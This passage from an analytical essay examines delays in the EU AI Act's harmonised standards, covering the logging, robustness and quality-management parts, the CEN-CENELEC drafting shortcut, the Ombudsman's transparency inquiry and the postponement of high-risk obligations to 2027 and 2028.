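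Bisconti's 2024 slide shows a conflict between privacy and accuracy, and resolving it is a decision of this kind. Gornet suggests that sector standards could help, because a committee can set priorities more easily for one use than for all of them. Bisconti and Galisai accept that tolerance for error depends partly on "societal expectations". Their scheme would give people who know the field more influence over the choice, but this is an improvement only if patients have a say as well as hospitals and manufacturers. The white paper does not discuss who should take part.

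Tartaro proposes that providers keep a "compliance case", an auditable record of the risks they found, the evidence and alternatives they considered, and the reasons for their choices. This is close to Bisconti's assurance case and mainly adds an explicit justification of the value judgements. A provider could put both in one document. However, the resemblance gives Bisconti little independent support, because Tartaro's acknowledgements thank Bisconti as a colleague, and one of the thesis supervisors was Enrico Panai, who has also been involved in the framework.

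Fundamental rights are even harder to turn into thresholds. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that technical standards cannot certify compliance with those rights, because violations depend on the circumstances and a court has to establish them. A clinical profile could require equal sensitivity for women and men, but a woman to whom the model wrongly gave low priority might still have a discrimination claim. This objection applies to sectoral profiles as much as to general standards. Bisconti and Galisai can partly answer it because they promise only a way to hold providers accountable, not a guarantee of perfect behaviour.

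### Who would write the profiles, and what happens until then

Even one profile for all of medicine might be too broad. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) compared two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the kidney cancer study, the researchers attacked the model with six kinds of image manipulation, each at three strengths. In the tuberculosis study, they trained the model on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and also tested it on American X-rays. Both teams compared the same performance measure before and after the change, but they tested for different risks. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that a robustness standard must specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable and under which disturbances.

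Their own layered scheme is very close to Bisconti's, and they published it about three months before the white paper, which does not cite it. General standards would contain "contextual hooks", and standards for each domain would list the likely disturbances and guide the choice of tests. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of current methods, to which providers could contribute. Methods that providers contributed would be informative only, so following them would bring no presumption of conformity. In the white paper, Bisconti and Galisai also call for regularly updated libraries of stress tests, but they do not say who would maintain them.

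Neither proposal assigns the sector documents to particular committees. JTC 21 would probably have to work with the committees for medical devices or railways, because it knows the AI methods and they know the hazards. Gornet imagines a working group for every sector the Act affects, and others for particular technologies, and concludes that the standards bodies could not handle so many.

The legal mandate is also in dispute. Gornet believes that the Commission asked for horizontal standards and would have to issue new requests for each sector. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the 2023 request allowed specifications for particular domains and uses where relevant. But the Commission had replaced that request by the time they wrote, so their argument depends on the 2025 version allowing the same.

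Until a profile exists, the provider of the triage model has to choose a threshold and defend it. When nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release, with few users at first, safeguards, and monitoring for early signs of harm. A hospital might start with one ward and have a nurse check every decision. That would limit the damage from a bad threshold, but the provider would still need to complete the conformity assessment before the first ward used the system. A regulatory sandbox, a test environment supervised by a national authority, would let the provider gather evidence earlier. Tamponi and colleagues recommend sandboxes designed for particular sectors, although the Act requires only general national ones.

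## Why the standards are late and what the delay changed

Sectoral profiles are still some way off because the general standards they would build on are late. The Commission's request of May 2023 gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025. By that month the target had moved to August, and the two bodies said they would miss that too. Kroet reported for Euronews, in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, that they expected the work to run into 2026 because each draft still had to go through editing, an assessment by the Commission, consultation and votes. Sven Stevenson, an official at the Dutch data protection authority, had told Euronews in December 2024 that time was "starting to run out". At the time, most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

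In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC set a new target, the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures they adopted to meet it.

### How late the framework is

According to its catalogue entry, the draft of the logging part was due to go to public enquiry by 12 February 2025. It did so on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months late. The entry forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, five months after the end of the quarter the boards had chosen and just over two years after the first deadline.

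The February date was probably never realistic. It must come from the plan for the single framework, a project that began only a year before the request's deadline. The comment period on the working draft closed on 10 December 2024, which left two months to turn the comments into a public text.

The other parts are harder to date. DIN sells the draft on human oversight, so that text has at least left the committee. In January 2026, a single text still covered both accuracy and robustness. DIN opened its project for the robustness part on 4 August 2026, two days after most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

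### What slowed the work

The enquiry was due to open in February 2025, while European Commission officials were reviewing all the drafts for the AI Act. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. All three criticisms could be made of the framework, because it consisted largely of high-level requirements and references to other standards. Most of the fifteen months therefore went into replacing a text that the Commission was unlikely to accept.

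The officials used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC, and they plan to use it again for the final assessment. Under the checklist, tests should be reproducible, and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard should also avoid "unsuitably repeating legal requirements", and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than a company and its competence or resources. The logging draft could still be faulted on the last two points, because it repeats parts of Article 12 and its clause on traceability begins "The provider shall".

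Changes to the law and the request also caused delays, since the first request predated the final AI Act. The European Commission announced in its standardisation programme for 2024 that it intended to revise the request, but it adopted the new version only in June 2025. So the experts wrote the whole first text under a request they knew would change. The officials at their meetings could warn them about the changes, which probably limited the disruption.

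The committee also could not simply adopt existing international standards. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a way to meet the Act's quality-management duty. It ruled the standard unsuitable because the standard and the Act differed in their aims and in what they meant by "risk", so JTC 21 had to write its own.

Another cause is the size of the committee, JTC 21. To reduce the delay, the boards gave the most delayed drafts to a few people, which suggests that they thought the full groups were too slow. CEN and CENELEC present the wide participation in JTC 21 as a strength, and having to satisfy so many interests may well improve the text.

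Many of the experts, including Bisconti, work on the standards alongside another job. Organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions get EU grants, but the grants have to cover standards in every field. The trade union confederation ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year, and Small Business Standards €1.65 million. The Commission lists the length of the process and the cost of taking part among these organisations' main difficulties. Delay increases both, and a large company can more easily afford to keep an expert on the committee for another year.

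The technical obstacles that Bisconti and Galisai describe explain some parts of the delay better than others. Engineers have recorded events in software for decades, so immature test methods can hardly be the main reason the logging part was fifteen months late. Immature methods more convincingly explain the delay in accuracy and robustness, which are further behind. The first standard finished was on quality management, which concerns a provider's procedures and does not require measuring how well a model performs.

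### The October 2025 shortcut

The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". The drafts would go to public enquiry as usual. If the result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version.

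CEN and CENELEC did not name the six drafts in their announcement, but the framework was probably among them, at least in part. Its enquiry was by then eight months overdue, and the boards had a fairly short list of drafts to choose from. Quality management was no longer on that list because it was about to go to enquiry.

Both measures weaken the usual safeguards. Most experts in a working group would see the text only when it was nearly finished and have little chance to change its structure. The national bodies would lose their second vote. If a hospital association pointed out during the enquiry that the rule on keeping logs was unworkable, the committee could agree, but the standard would still be published with the flaw. Providers that built their logging to the first edition might then have to change it for the second.

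CEN-CENELEC reply that the group only consolidates the drafts, that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, and that the measure is temporary. They add that they consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and small firms. The open enquiry is their strongest point, because the national bodies can still vote down a bad draft. But a body that supports most of a draft must either accept its flaws for now or delay the whole standard.

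A shortcut at this stage might also save less time than expected. The Commission still has to assess the published text, and it could refuse to cite the standard because of a fault that the drafters could have corrected after the enquiry.

The quality-management standard seems to have gone through the formal vote after all. The logging draft of May 2026 refers to it as "FprEN 18286", and CEN uses the prefix "FprEN" for final drafts put to a vote. The logging part is forecast to take a full year from enquiry to publication, which also looks more like the normal route than the short one.

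### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Knowing who drafts the standards matters more when the group is small. Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman about this on 16 July 2025, three months before the boards' decision. It wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, with public affiliations, minutes and working documents. It also wanted consultants to declare their interests and clients. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September.

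The European Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It concluded that the Court's ruling in favour of disclosure does not extend to drafts, agendas or minutes, and that it must refuse access to them because their release would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure also covers minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out how the Commission could legally demand more openness.

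The Commission responded to the charge that large companies dominate the committee by citing a survey that JTC 21's inclusiveness group began in March 2025. Civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the charge, but a head count doesn't show who does most of the writing, and the categories are loose. Someone like Bisconti, who also has a link to a consultancy, could reasonably count as an academic.

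Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The headline of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, mentions this request but not the finding in the Commission's favour.

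The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow its suggestions, and the Commission says it cannot dictate how private organisations draft standards. Unless CEN and CENELEC decide to publish more, outsiders will not be able to see who proposed or opposed a clause in the framework.

### A later start for the high-risk rules

The delay also changed the law. The European Parliament and the Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 8 July 2026, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July, nine days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

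| Type of high-risk AI system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed uses, such as recruitment | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in products under other EU safety law, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

According to the regulation's second recital, compliance had become more burdensome than expected because of the "delayed preparation of standards" and because member states were late in setting up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. The original dates might therefore have slipped even if the standards had been finished, but a private committee's timetable still helped to determine when the law would take effect.

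The delay gave providers more time, but it also postponed protection for the people their systems affect. The provider of a recruitment tool that wrongly rejects an applicant in the spring of 2027 will not yet be bound by the Act's duties on human oversight, accuracy and logging. The applicant can still rely on data protection and discrimination law, but may find it harder to prove a case without the logs that Article 12 would have required.

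### The first citation and the time left for the framework

The remaining steps can take almost a year, as they did for the quality-management standard, EN 18286:2026. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* notes that the draft came out for consultation on 30 October 2025. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es confirms the citation in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* and reports that the Commission announced it on 19 October.

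Providers can now use EN 18286 as a recognised standard for their internal procedures, such as how they document decisions and assign responsibility. They still have to devise their own evidence for the system's logs, human oversight and accuracy. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything", which overstates the gain for providers.

The same pace gives a rough idea of when the logging part could follow. The last column instead is the catalogue's forecast plus the three months the Commission took between adoption and citation.

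| Step | EN 18286 | Logging at the same pace | Logging on the catalogue's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry opens | 30 October 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 28 May 2026 |
| Adoption or publication | 12 July 2026 | February 2027 | 30 May 2027 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | May 2027 | About September 2027 |

Both estimates put the citation before December 2027, but the later one would leave the maker of a recruitment tool only about three months to adapt. Many providers will presumably work from the draft and accept the risk that it changes. The logging part depends on the risk-management standard, so any delay to that standard could delay the logging part too.

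The slower parts have almost no time to spare. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a part would have to enter its enquiry by about 18 December 2026 for the Official Journal to cite it by 2 December 2027. A part that starts later could make up time if CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote. Otherwise, the duties on recruitment tools will apply before the standard meant to help providers meet them has any legal effect. Makers of AI for medical devices have eight more months.

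### What the Commission could do instead

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the European Commission can adopt "common specifications" in certain cases, including when the standards bodies miss the deadline in the request. These are the Commission's own technical rules, and they also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it was concerned about the delay but had no plans for common specifications at that stage. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

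Guidance is quicker to produce, but it gives providers no presumption of conformity. Common specifications would provide one, but the Commission would then have to settle the technical questions that JTC 21 has worked on for years, with fewer experts and no need for consensus. Its reluctance to adopt them is understandable while the drafts are still changing, but will be harder to defend if the accuracy and robustness parts are not ready by late 2027.

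In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. It would speed up standardisation and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes openness in computing. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so it will probably come too late to make much difference to the framework.
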